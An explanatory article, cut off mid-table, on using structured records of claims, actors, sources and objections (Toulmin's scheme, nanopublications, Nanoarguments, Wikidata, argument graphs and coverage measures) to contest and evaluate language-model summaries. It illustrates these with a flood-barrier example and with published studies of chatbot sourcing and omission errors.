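# Structured records of claims, sources and objections as a way to contest a language model's summaries

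## Why a generated summary is hard to dispute, and what a structured record adds

A structured record of a text stores its claims, who makes them, their sources and the objections to them as separate, linked items. Researchers now build such records to accompany summaries written by large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's generated search answers. These summaries are fluent and quick to read, but they tend to merge statements from different people, based on different evidence, into one even-toned account. A reader who doubts part of a summary cannot easily tell who made the claim or what evidence supports it. A structured record keeps these parts separate, so a reader can dispute one of them. Some records only store claims, while others also apply fixed logical rules to them and return a ruling.

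Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a flood barrier works. The summary includes the sentence "The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent" and links to a report. The agency that built the barrier wrote the report, which covers two dry years. An insurer objects that losses fell by just as much upstream, where the barrier has no effect.

The sentence doesn't say who is making the claim, so a reader cannot allow for the agency's interest in its own barrier looking good. It also omits the limit to two dry years, which turns a statement about a short and untypical period into one about the barrier in general. It doesn't mention that the insurer disagrees. The link does little to help, because it leads to a report that contains the 40 per cent figure but doesn't mention the insurer.

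### How often cited summaries go wrong

AI assistants' answers to news questions can omit who made a claim, who disputes it and what qualifies it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Asked about China's exports, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and gave only one of them. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or 11 per cent. According to its source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change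 had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 per cent.

The journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31 per cent of answers. That category covers claims that the cited source does not contain, attributions that are wrong or that nobody can verify, and answers with no link to a specific page. Accuracy came next at 20 per cent, followed by missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini raised the overall sourcing figure, with serious faults in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

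These rates describe the assistants of late May and early June 2025, and on the BBC's own questions the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in six months. The raters worked for broadcasters, which have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their material. Some organisations' raters may also have been stricter than others, since the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across organisations. The EBU was still quoting the overall figures in July 2026, when one of its managers complained that AI companies make bylines invisible to audiences, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

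A newer study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), checked generated answers claim by claim. It ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared, together with the pages they cited. A language model split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each of 98,020 claims with the text of the cited pages. It judged that 11.0 per cent lacked proper support, which Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported in November as one claim in nine. For 7.0 per cent of claims, no cited page mentioned the matter. A cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages conflicted with each other in 1.4 per cent. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its cited source, the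 craft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

Xu and colleagues measured whether the overviews' claims agreed with the cited pages, not whether they were true. Two people re-labelled a sample of 100 of the checking model's verdicts and ended up agreeing with 98, though the extraction step before it had missed about one fact in six. The more serious doubt concerns pages that the researchers could not collect, such as Facebook posts and YouTube videos. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from one in nine to about 5.3 per cent. Some weather figures also changed between the overview and the collection of the page, which raised the count, so one in nine is best read as an upper figure. Better sources would not obviously lower it, because the credibility of the cited sites had little connection with how faithfully the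 overviews used them.

Answers can become more accurate while becoming harder to trace to their sources. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the *New York Times* before and after Google moved its overviews from the Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Google replied that the study had "serious holes" and that the question set contained errors. Oumi counted whole answers, so its 56 per cent is not directly comparable with the figure of one in nine. Counted Oumi's way, 58 per cent of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained at least one claim without proper support.

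The barrier sentence would not be counted among these failures, because the agency's report does contain the 40 per cent figure. A checker that compares claims with cited pages would mark the sentence as clearly supported. A journalist rating for context might catch the problem, but only if they already knew about the dry years and the insurer. A model could therefore make no unsupported claims and still give the reader of that sentence nothing to dispute.

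### Claims, sources and actors

A claim is a single statement that someone can support or dispute on its own. Its source is the document, dataset or person it comes from. Its actor is the person or body that makes it, along with any interest they have in its being believed. Source and actor often differ. In one answer that the EBU and BBC's journalists examined, Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of fires around Los Angeles. Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, had made the claim. ZDF was the source and Barnes the actor, and a link to ZDF's page would not have distinguished them.

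Extraction means turning prose into the items of a structured record. Language models now usually do this. Provenance is the recorded path from a claim back to its source, including who or what extracted or changed it. An argument graph is a structured record whose items are connected by links such as "supports" and "attacks". Some systems add fixed rules that compute results from the items, such as a rule that a claim is unsupported while an objection to its only evidence remains unanswered. The record and its rules together form a symbolic layer. Contesting a summary means disputing a particular part of it so that the effect of the dispute is visible and recorded.

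### The parts of an argument

To link the items in a record, designers need a theory of what an argument consists of. Many take theirs from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) replaced the logician's premises and conclusion with six parts. In his example, which ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* sets out, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, since people born there generally are.

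In the barrier case, the claim is that the barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent. The grounds, which Toulmin called data, are the facts behind it: losses below the barrier were 40 per cent lower in the two years after it opened than before. The warrant is the rule that lets the grounds count for the claim, here something like "if losses fall after a barrier opens, the barrier caused the fall". Nobody in the example has written the warrant down. Spinuzzi, in his notes on Toulmin's book, observes that people state their data openly and mostly leave their warrants implicit.

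Backing gives the warrant its authority. For the barrier, it might be studies in which protected stretches of river did better than unprotected ones in the same weather. The qualifier marks how far the claim goes. Toulmin had in mind words like "presumably", which mark a claim's strength, but a limit of scope such as "in two dry years" can also qualify a claim. The rebuttal names the circumstances in which the warrant fails. Here, it would fail if something else, such as dry weather, lowered losses everywhere. The two dry years are therefore both a limit on the claim and a possible rival explanation for the fall in losses.

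As Spinuzzi notes, any part of the scheme can also become the claim of a separate argument, so a reader who doubts the loss figures can ask for the grounds behind them. This is convenient for a database because it can use one kind of item at every level. It also means that no record is ever complete, and somebody has to decide where to stop.

Another, less visible decision is whether to link an objection to the claim or to the warrant. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a short specification from the British government's defence research laboratory, defines the rebuttal as the circumstances that would set the warrant aside, but its list of links has the rebuttal contradicting the claim. Linking the insurer's objection to the claim would misrepresent the insurer as asserting that the barrier does not work, when the insurer has argued only that the agency's figures do not show that it works.

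### Three targets for an objection

An objection is a reason against a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose an engineer uses the barrier's operating log to show that the gates never closed in those two dry years. This is an objection to the claim itself, because a barrier that stood open the whole time cannot have cut any losses, whatever the loss figures are.

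If the agency had left farms out of its loss figures, the objection would be to the evidence. The claim would lose its support but might still be true, and better figures could restore that support. The agency's interest in the result is also an objection to the evidence, but a weak one, because interested parties are often right. Their interest is mainly a reason to check more carefully how they collected their numbers.

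The insurer accepts the figures but disputes the inference. It argues that if losses fell by 40 per cent both below the barrier and above it, where the barrier could have no effect, then the barrier accounts for 40 − 40 = 0 percentage points of the fall. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It works only if losses on both stretches of river would have changed in the same way without the barrier. The agency could dispute that assumption, perhaps by showing that the upstream towns had moved houses off the flood plain in the same years.

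Theorists of argument call an objection to the claim rebutting, an objection to the evidence undermining, and an objection to the inference undercutting. (Toulmin's "rebuttal" is closest to undercutting.) The distinction is useful in practice because each kind of objection calls for a different correction. The engineer's log would require deleting the summary's sentence altogether. The insurer's objection removes only the credit given to the barrier, leaving the true sentence "Flood losses fell by 40 per cent in the two dry years after the barrier opened".

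A small structured record of the dispute could look like this:

| Item | Kind | Actor | Source | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent | Claim | The agency | The agency's report | |
| Losses below the barrier were 40 per cent lower in the two years after it opened | Evidence | The agency | The agency's report | Supports the claim |
| Both years were dry | Qualifier | The agency | The agency's report | Limits the claim |
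| If losses fall after a barrier opens, the barrier caused the fall | Warrant | Nobody stated it | Added during extraction | Joins the evidence to the claim |
| Losses fell as much upstream, where the barrier has no effect | Objection | The insurer | The insurer's statement | Attacks the warrant |

Without a row for the warrant, the insurer's objection could only be linked to the claim or the evidence, and either link would misstate the objection. But the warrant's wording came from the person or program that extracted the argument, not from the agency, and it may make the agency's reasoning cruder than it was. The row's provenance therefore has to show who or what supplied the wording, and the agency has to be able to object to it.

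People kept such records by hand long before language models. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed IBIS (Issue-Based Information System) for working through planning disputes. Participants wrote down an issue as a question, the positions that answered it, and the arguments for and against each position. In the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built gIBIS, a graphical version that displayed the network of issues, positions and arguments on screen as it grew. Users of both systems had to divide their own discussion into pieces and label each one, which was slow and interrupted the conversation. Language models now do much of this work, but they introduce errors of their own.

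### Five steps of contesting a summary

We can divide contesting a summary into five steps. This division is meant for comparing systems and does not come from the literature on argument.

1. **Find the claim.** A reader first has to isolate the statement in dispute. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected contained about 13 claims each on average and cited about eight pages, and one sentence of prose can hold several claims. "The barrier has proved its worth, cutting losses by 40 per cent" contains a measurement, a causal claim and a verdict. In a record each has its own entry.

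2. **Trace it to its source.** The path has to lead to the actor and the original evidence, and a link often stops short of both. Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page. The page credited "some media outlets" and pointed to an article in *Le Monde*, which was behind a paywall, and there the EBU and BBC's journalists lost the trail. Few readers get even that far, since only 4 per cent of respondents in a Reuters Institute survey said that they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

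3. **Object to a specific part.** The insurer needs a way to accept the loss figures and dispute the inference. A button that marks a whole answer as bad cannot express that, and neither can a record that has entries for claims and sources but none for warrants.

4. **See what the objection changes.** If the same summary goes on to recommend a second barrier, the insurer's point weakens that recommendation as well, and a reader should be able to follow the effect from one to the other. In prose this means rereading everything. An argument graph contains the path, and fixed rules can compute the result, which raises the further question of who may dispute the rules.

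5. **Have the objection recorded and answered.** A reader can tell a chatbot about the upstream losses and get a better paragraph in return, but the next person to ask may well get the old one. A record can keep the objection, its author and its date next to the claim, where the agency can reply and others can judge the reply. An objection that fails is worth keeping too. If the agency shows that the upstream towns had moved their houses, the next reader to think of the upstream comparison will find it there with the answer attached.

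## Nanopublications and Wikidata: claims published as separate records with their sources

An objection helps later readers only if it is stored where they can find it. Nanopublications and Wikidata both store claims, and some of the disagreement about them, in public and outside any company's chatbot. A nanopublication is a small signed record, usually of a single claim, that a person or program publishes to a shared network. Wikidata is the free database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes. Neither system determines which claims are correct. Both store plain data that any program can read, so the records will still be usable after today's language models are gone.

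### The parts of a nanopublication

Paul Groth and two colleagues described nanopublications in 2010 as a way to publish single scientific claims. The format uses RDF (Resource Description Framework), a web standard that breaks information into a subject, a relation and an object. Each record has three parts, according to the documentation of nanopub, a Python library for writing them. The assertion is the claim itself. The provenance describes how the assertion came about, for example through what kind of study. The publication information covers the record as a whole, including who created it, when, and under what licence.

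Here is the flood agency's claim as a nanopublication, with the computer syntax put into words:

```
ASSERTION
  claim-1     is a               statement
  claim-1     has text           "The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent."
  claim-1     cites as evidence  the agency's report

PROVENANCE
  assertion   attributed to      the flood agency
  assertion   derived from       the agency's report

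PUBLICATION INFORMATION
  record-1    created by         summary-bot
  record-1    created on         12 May 2026
  record-1    licence            free reuse
  record-1    signature          made with summary-bot's key
```

The record can attribute the claim to the agency and its publication to the bot, so a reader can see that a program did the extraction. But only the bot has signed the record. If it dropped the words "in two dry years" from the agency's sentence, the signature proves that the bot published the broader claim, not that the agency made it. The record also has no standard entry for the agency's interest in the result, so a reader has to know about that already, or somebody has to publish it as a separate statement.

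### Signing, identifying and correcting a record

A publisher signs a record with a private key. The record includes the matching public key, which lets anyone check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. The record's address, called a Trusty URI, contains a hash, a short code computed from the content. If someone changes "40" to "14", the hash of the new content no longer matches the one in the address.

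Readers can therefore check a copy without trusting the server that supplied it. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026), a conference paper by the network's builders, describes how servers called registries check the address and signature of each new record and then copy records from one another. This copying can keep a claim available after the registry that first accepted it closes.

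Nobody can edit such a record, because any edit would break the match with its address. An author who finds a mistake instead publishes a second record that retracts the first or replaces it with a corrected version. Registries keep the original and flag it as invalid. According to nanopub, a retraction counts only if the author signs it with the same key as the original. Other people can publish their own records that dispute or correct the original, as Nanodash's *If I find an error in a nanopublication* (2026) explains. That help page is a nanopublication, and it replaced an earlier version in June 2026.

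A weakness of this arrangement is that the retraction is in a different record, so a person or model with a saved copy of the original sees no sign of it. In *How to automatically find out whether a nanopublication is retracted?* (Anatoly, 2025), a user of the network asked its mailing list how a program could check. Another user pointed to public servers that he queried to filter out retracted records. Software can therefore find retractions, but only if its developers make it check for them.

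Losing a key is a harder problem, because the author can no longer retract anything. *Knowledge Space* (Kuhn, 2026), a design for a worldwide network of such records, proposes that an author who has lost a key publish a new identity record declaring the old key obsolete, sign all genuine records again, and persuade trusted colleagues to approve the new identity. Kuhn admits that the persuading happens mostly outside the network.

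### An objection as a separate record

Until recently, publishers of nanopublications had no agreed set of links for arguing with one another. Balseiro, in *Nanoarguments*, a specification now at version 0.1.1, supplies one. Every contribution is a statement or a question, and authors may add a narrower type such as hypothesis, evidence or argument. Five links then connect statements to each other:

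| Link | Meaning | Example from the barrier dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Argues for the target | Losses below the barrier were 40 per cent lower in the two years after it opened |
| Disputes | Argues against the target | The gates never closed in those two years |
| Qualifies | Sets a condition or limit on the target | Both years were dry |
| Agrees with | Endorses the target | A town below the barrier accepts the agency's claim |
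| Extends | Builds on the target | A second barrier would cut losses in the next valley |

Balseiro took nearly all of this from existing vocabularies. The five links come from CiTO, a vocabulary for labelling why one paper cites another. The basic types "statement" and "question" come from schema.org, the markup that search engines read, and the narrower types come from SIO, a general vocabulary for science. The links for authorship and derivation come from PROV-O, and the link "in reply to" comes from Activity Streams. Web Annotation provides a way to attach a statement to an exact passage. Balseiro added only two links, "tests" and "implements", and marked both as proposals. This reuse lets a program that doesn't know the narrower types still read the text and follow the links.

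The insurer can now object without touching the agency's record:

```
ASSERTION
  objection-1   is a           statement
  objection-1   has text       "Losses fell as much upstream, where the
                                barrier has no effect."
  objection-1   disputes       claim-1
  objection-1   in reply to    claim-1

PROVENANCE
  assertion     attributed to  the insurer

PUBLICATION INFORMATION
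  record-2      created by     the insurer
  record-2      signature      made with the insurer's key
```

To object, the insurer needs only the address of claim-1. Anyone who queries the network for statements that refer to that claim will get the objection, its author and the type of link. The agency can answer with a third record that disputes objection-1.

However, the link "disputes" is too coarse for this objection. The insurer is objecting to the inference, but its record looks the same as one for the engineer's objection to the claim itself. Balseiro's worked example has the same problem. It starts with the claim that people with certain gut bacteria respond more strongly to mRNA vaccines. One participant replies that diet could explain the correlation, and a medical bot warns against drawing causal conclusions without intervention studies. Both replies are objections to the step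 from correlation to cause, but the example records the first as "disputes" and the second as "qualifies".

The insurer could get around this by publishing the agency's unstated warrant as a separate statement and disputing that. It could also object only to the word "cut" in the agency's sentence, because the specification lets an objection pick out a phrase. For communities that want all six of Toulmin's parts, Balseiro recommends an extension, the Argument Model Ontology, in which every argument must have a warrant. She left the ontology out of the core because it would force every statement to be part of a Toulmin argument, and many contributions are not.

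### Whose records a reader sees

An open network attracts spam, so registries need a way to decide whose records to accept. The builders' method scores accounts rather than claims. A registry names a starting group of trusted people, who share a total trust score of 1. Everyone in the network keeps a tenth of what they receive and divides the rest equally among the people they endorse.

Suppose the starting group has ten members. The root keeps a tenth of the total score of 1, so each member receives 0.9 / 10 = 0.09. A member keeps 0.009 and passes on 0.081. If that member endorses a thousand invented accounts, they share that 0.081, which is what a single honest colleague would have received. An attacker therefore gains no extra score by inventing identities. An account's score determines how many records it may publish. The builders have proved that the total can never exceed 1, but they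 have not yet tested the method against real attackers.

An account gets no publishing quota unless a chain of endorsements reaches it. To object, the insurer would have to find someone to vouch for it or a registry with a different starting group. Kuhn compares such a choice of trusted people to a filter bubble, but argues that readers can inspect this one and switch to another at any time. That is a fair defence for readers who know the setting exists, but most people would probably keep the default.

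### Wikidata's statements and ranks

Wikidata, which started in 2012, is a central database that anyone can edit. According to Hogan, Lassila and Hendler in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, thousands of active editors maintain more than 100 million entities there in hundreds of languages. An entity can be a person, a town, a gene or a flood barrier.

Each statement about an entity has a property and a value, such as "cost: £200 million". Qualifiers add limits or details, such as the year to which the figure applies. References give the source. If the agency's accounts and the national auditor disagree about the cost, Wikidata can hold both figures:

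| Property | Value | Qualifier | Reference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £200 million | Point in time: 2019 | The agency's accounts | Normal |
| Cost | £260 million | Point in time: 2019 | The auditor's report | Normal |

Each Wikidata statement has a rank, which is the closest thing Wikidata has to a verdict on it. New statements start as normal. Editors can mark a statement as preferred if it is the most current or best supported, or as deprecated if it is known to be wrong. A deprecated statement stays in the database, with a reason if the editor gives one, which helps stop others from adding the same mistake from the same source.

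Ranks matter because the simplest kind of query returns only the best-ranked value. If an editor marks the auditor's figure as preferred, a program that looks up the barrier's cost this way gets £260 million and no sign that the agency disagrees. The agency's figure is still in the database, and the edit history shows who changed the rank, but the program's user sees neither. Any editor who knows about the change can challenge it.

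Wikidata editors can add a statement without a reference, and many references only name the Wikipedia edition from which somebody copied the value. A count of statements with references therefore overstates how many of them a reader could trace to an original source.

Wikidata also handles reasons poorly. An editor can add a qualifier naming who disputes a statement, but the objection itself has to go in prose on a discussion page. The agency's 40 per cent claim would be much harder to enter than a structure's cost, length or opening date. Editors choose from properties the community has agreed on, and they would probably have to propose a new one for the share of losses that a structure prevents.

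### Language models as readers and writers of records

A language model can look facts up in such a database instead of relying on what it learned in training. It turns the user's question into a query, runs it, and writes an answer from the rows that come back, each with its own address and perhaps a reference. In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that develops Wikidata, opened a version that programs can search by meaning, without using the database's query language. *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination* (Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) includes Sören Auer's description of his assistant ORKG ASK, a similar tool that answers research questions by drawing on a database of papers' main contributions.

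Structured input does not guarantee an answer that readers can contest. A model that receives both cost figures can still write "The barrier cost about £230 million" and drop the references. The builders of the nanopublication network present it as a reliable source for AI agents, but the tests in *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* measured speed. With 400,000 records, a trial network answered about 6,900 queries a second, at an average of 2.3 milliseconds each. At that speed, a model could consult the records while it writes, but the tests do not show whether its answers would then be more accurate or easier to dispute.

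Models have also begun to write records. Knowledge Pixels, the company that develops much of the nanopublication software, offers an add-on that lets coding agents such as Claude Code publish under their own names. In Balseiro's example, one of the two bots answers the objection about diet by noting that the study controlled for fibre intake. The specification treats both people and bots as authors and does not require a label to distinguish them, so a reader may have to look up an identifier to learn whether a person wrote an objection.

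### Why few people publish claims this way

Nanopublications are now sixteen years old but are still little used. On 4 May 2026 the main registry held 79,672 of them, signed by 616 people and programs. One program, the FIP Wizard, had signed about 41 per cent of those that the builders could attribute, and the ten most active signers had signed about 87 per cent. The FIP Wizard is a questionnaire tool that research communities use to describe how they manage data, so many of the records are probably not claims that anybody would want to dispute. The project behind Nanoarguments started only in April 2026, and it had not yet begun its trials with research groups when its funder, NLnet, described it in *Nanoarguments*.

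Part of the reason is that entering the barrier claim by hand takes work. Someone has to isolate it, choose its type and links, find an identifier for the agency and set up a signing key. Publishers have tried to build these steps into work that researchers already do. ARPHA's *FAIRer knowledge about biodiversity with AI-friendly nanopublications at Biodiversity Data Journal* describes a pilot that publishes findings as nanopublications alongside the journal's ordinary articles.

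Many claims also don't fit the form. Kuhn wants the network to express everything in formal logic, and his standard example, that a gene is related to Alzheimer's disease, needs only two things and a relation. The barrier claim involves a cause, a percentage, a period and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Nanoarguments avoids the problem by storing the claim as an ordinary sentence and formalising only the links around it. This makes entry much easier and allows almost any claim, but a computer can no longer match "The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent" with the equivalent "Flood damage fell by two-fifths thanks to the barrier". Balseiro leaves merging equivalent claims to later work, so objections to one wording will not automatically appear beside the other.

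Incentives may be the largest obstacle. Structured data has spread widely where publishers benefit from it. Hogan and colleagues point out that most websites now contain machine-readable descriptions of their content, which Google uses to show richer search results. A website owner can see the benefit within days. A researcher who publishes a careful objection as a nanopublication gets little credit, because universities and funders mostly count papers. But a reader who commented on Kuhn's draft in 2023 warned that if institutions counted nanopublications too, researchers would produce them in bulk and paper mills would join in.

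Hogan and colleagues are less worried by the slow progress. They regard poor tools and an overly academic culture as early, temporary problems, and they argue that language models have revived interest in the project. Defenders of structured records can add that models now do the clerical work that put people off, which is a good answer to the complaint about labour. A model could draft the barrier record in seconds, and even an imperfect draft could save time.

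But somebody still has to open the agency's report to notice that the draft leaves out the two dry years. *Stackable Citation Knowledge* (Fouilloux, 2026) summarises a paper on climate and biodiversity research whose authors also published it as 21 nanopublications. The summary lists content invented by language models and checking after publication as open problems. To address them, the authors plan to separate unchecked claims, claims confirmed by the original researchers, and findings replicated by independent teams. That seems sensible, but confirming a claim takes an expert's time and replicating it takes far more. Because extracting claims takes little effort, the network could easily fill with records that stay unchecked, which would increase the need to reward checking.

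### Disputing the barrier sentence with these records

A reader who wants to dispute the chatbot's sentence about the barrier may find a record that already isolates the claim, but still has to connect that record to the sentence on the screen. Nanoarguments can attach a statement to a passage by storing the exact words along with those just before and after them. This works for a published report, but a chatbot may word its next answer differently, and then the stored quotation matches nothing. To be quoted this way, a summary would need a fixed text and address.

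Nanopublications do best at tracing claims. For the Los Angeles fires, a record could credit Clair Barnes with the analysis and give ZDF's page as the source, two roles that Copilot confused. A Wikidata reference usually leads to the page, and the reader has to find out who did the analysis.

A reader can object more precisely when the argument is divided into smaller records. If claim-1 is the only record of the agency's case, a complaint that the loss figures omit farms and the insurer's complaint about the upstream losses are both recorded as "disputes claim-1". If the figures and the warrant have separate records, a reader can link each complaint to the one it disputes. Someone has to create those records first, and the agency has little reason to do so.

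Readers mostly have to work out for themselves what the objection changes. A query can find the recommendation for a second barrier if it has a record that names claim-1 as its basis. The insurer's objection doesn't change that record, because Nanoarguments has no rule that marks a conclusion as weakened. In Wikidata, lowering a statement's rank immediately changes what simple queries return for it, but leaves other statements that depend on it unchanged.

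Both systems preserve disagreements well. The insurer's objection stays on the network with the insurer's name and the date, and the agency can reply to it years later. But the agency doesn't have to reply, and the chatbot's developer doesn't have to make the chatbot check the network.

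## Debate and court summaries checked against the arguments in the original

Researchers test summaries of long documents, such as transcripts of parliamentary debates or judges' opinions, by making a structured record of the arguments in the original and scoring how well the summary preserves them. This lets them measure omission, which occurs when a summary leaves out something readers need to understand the original.

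### An accurate summary that leaves out the losing side

Suppose a regional assembly debates whether to fund a second flood barrier. Four people speak:

- The flood agency repeats its claim that the first barrier cut losses by 40 per cent over two years.
- The insurer repeats its objection about the upstream losses.
- The opposition leader argues that moving the valley's exposed homes would protect more people for the same money.
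- The auditor presents costings that support the opposition leader.

The assembly approves the barrier, and a chatbot produces this summary:

> The assembly voted 31 to 24 to fund a second flood barrier. The flood agency said the first barrier had cut losses by 40 per cent. Construction will begin next spring.

Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but it omits the losing side's main argument, that moving homes would be a better use of the money, so a reader cannot tell why 24 members voted against.

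*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that checking each sentence of a summary against the transcript would not reveal omissions, because an omission leaves no words in the summary to check. In a similar case from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on court work, the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted a flawed summary of a Supreme Court judgment. The summary correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void, but it left out the court's rebuttal of the lower court and the evidence for its finding that one party had lacked the capacity to make decisions.

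### Building a graph of a parliamentary debate

To find omissions, a checker has to start from the original. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) starts from the proposal under debate. A European Parliament resolution consists of numbered provisions, which members discuss before voting. Each provision and each argument from the speeches becomes an item in an argument graph. A language model then compares the items in pairs and labels whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. An argument can link only to a provision or to an earlier argument.

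The researchers build a second graph from the summary. Both graphs contain the same provisions, so the researchers can compare how much support each provision has in the two graphs, even if the summary rewords every speech.

Every item begins with a base score between 0 and 1. Provisions start at 0.5, the midpoint. Arguments from speeches start at 0.2, which the researchers chose because it gave reasonable results in early trials. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD then adjusts the scores. It combines the strengths of an item's supporters, two at a time, so that strengths a and b become a + b − ab and each extra supporter adds a little less. It combines the attackers in the same way. An item with base score v, combined support S and combined attack A ends up with this strength:

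```
v + (1 − v) × (S − A)     if S is greater than A
v − v × (A − S)           otherwise
```

In the assembly's debate, nobody answers the insurer, so its objection stays at 0.2 and lowers the agency's argument to 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. The auditor's costings raise the opposition leader's argument to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The provision to fund the barrier ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.16) = 0.40, meaning it faced slightly more opposition than support. Only the agency's argument remains in the summary, so the provision rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

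Cunningham and colleagues propose five measures for checking a summary against the original. A faithful summary can omit some arguments, but it should keep about the same balance of support and opposition for each provision.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for the assembly summary |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Share of arguments with a path to some provision | Unchanged, at 100 per cent |
| Pro-con ratio | Share of the arguments bearing on a provision that favour it | Rises from 1 in 4 to 1 in 1 |
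| Acceptability | Whether the provision belongs to a set of arguments that can answer every attack on it | Changes from no to yes |
| Balance | Whether the provision's strength stays on the same side of 0.5 | Fails |
| Accuracy | Whether the strength stays within a set margin, here 0.1 | Fails |

The measures detect this omission, but they would barely have detected the loss of the insurer's objection alone. The provision's strength would have moved from 0.40 to 0.42, which would still pass on both balance and accuracy. Yet that objection, if correct, leaves the agency with no case. Because its base score is 0.2, it reduces the strength of the agency's argument by only a fifth, and its effect on the provision is smaller still.

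### Results from the European Parliament

The researchers took 511 arguments from three European Parliament debates held between 2006 and 2008. They first tested how well language models label the links on 481 pairs of arguments that experts in EU politics had labelled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts' label on 74 per cent of pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68 per cent. The experts agreed with one another on 76.6 per cent, so a model could hardly have done much better than Sonnet. The researchers chose Haiku to build the graphs because it was cheaper.

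They then scored summaries of two debates by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku:

| Share of provisions | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance preserved | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Strength within 0.1 | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

Provisions that members had contested often appeared in the summaries as widely supported. One such provision called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary included six arguments against the provision, but Haiku's included only one, that the resolution could worsen social inequality.

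Haiku's summary also contained three arguments for the provision. One was a sentence beginning "The consensus seemed to be", which names no speaker and calls for investment in education, research and innovation. It contains little about the Better Regulation programme, so its link to the programme is doubtful. The 0.89 may therefore partly result from errors in building the graph as well as from the summary's bias.

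The balance measure is also stricter than it looks. A provision that nobody discusses stays at exactly 0.5, and passes only if its strength in the summary is also exactly 0.5. For one debate, the researchers list the strengths of seven provisions, four of which stood at 0.50. Sonnet's move from 0.47 to 0.54 also fails on balance, although it is well within the accuracy margin. The acceptability measure gave high scores only because none of the provisions was acceptable to begin with.

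Cunningham and colleagues argue that new measures are needed because the standard ones often correlate poorly with human judgements of whether a summary is faithful. Standard measures include ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. The evidence of poor correlation comes from a 2019 study by Wojciech Kryściński and others, which predates today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues ran standard measures alongside their own but did not ask people to rate the summaries, so we cannot tell from their results whether the new measures come closer to human judgement.

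### Argument Representation Coverage

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) compared their measure, Argument Representation Coverage (ARC), with human ratings. ARC starts from the arguments that experts consider important enough to belong in a summary. In legal opinions, each argument has one of these roles: an issue the court must decide, a reason for its decision, or a conclusion. In scientific papers, the roles are the paper's own claims, background claims and data.

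GPT-4o splits each salient argument into single facts, and a filter removes any fact that does not follow from the argument. A judge model then marks each fact as supported by the summary, missing from it or misrepresented in it. The scores are simple averages:

```
score of an argument  =  its supported facts / all its facts
score of a summary    =  sum of its argument scores / number of salient arguments
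```

Suppose an expert marks three salient arguments in the assembly's debate. The first, the decision to fund the barrier, has one fact, which the summary includes, so it scores 1. The agency's argument has two facts, the 40 per cent fall and the two-year period, but the summary includes only the fall, so it scores 0.5. The opposition leader's argument scores 0. The summary's overall score is the average, (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

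Elaraby and Litman tested the measure on 87 summaries of legal opinions that two legal experts had rated for coverage. ARC's correlation with the experts' average rating was 0.59 with GPT-4o as judge and 0.64 with a version of DeepSeek-R1. The simplest form of ROUGE reached 0.54 and BERTScore 0.52. The improvement is real but modest, considering that ROUGE only counts words. ARC's greater benefit is that it identifies which facts are missing.

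Elaraby and Litman then scored eight small open models on 1,049 Canadian legal opinions and 40 papers on computer graphics. These are the results with DeepSeek-R1 as judge:

| Summary by | Score, opinions | Facts missing, opinions | Facts wrong, opinions | Score, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
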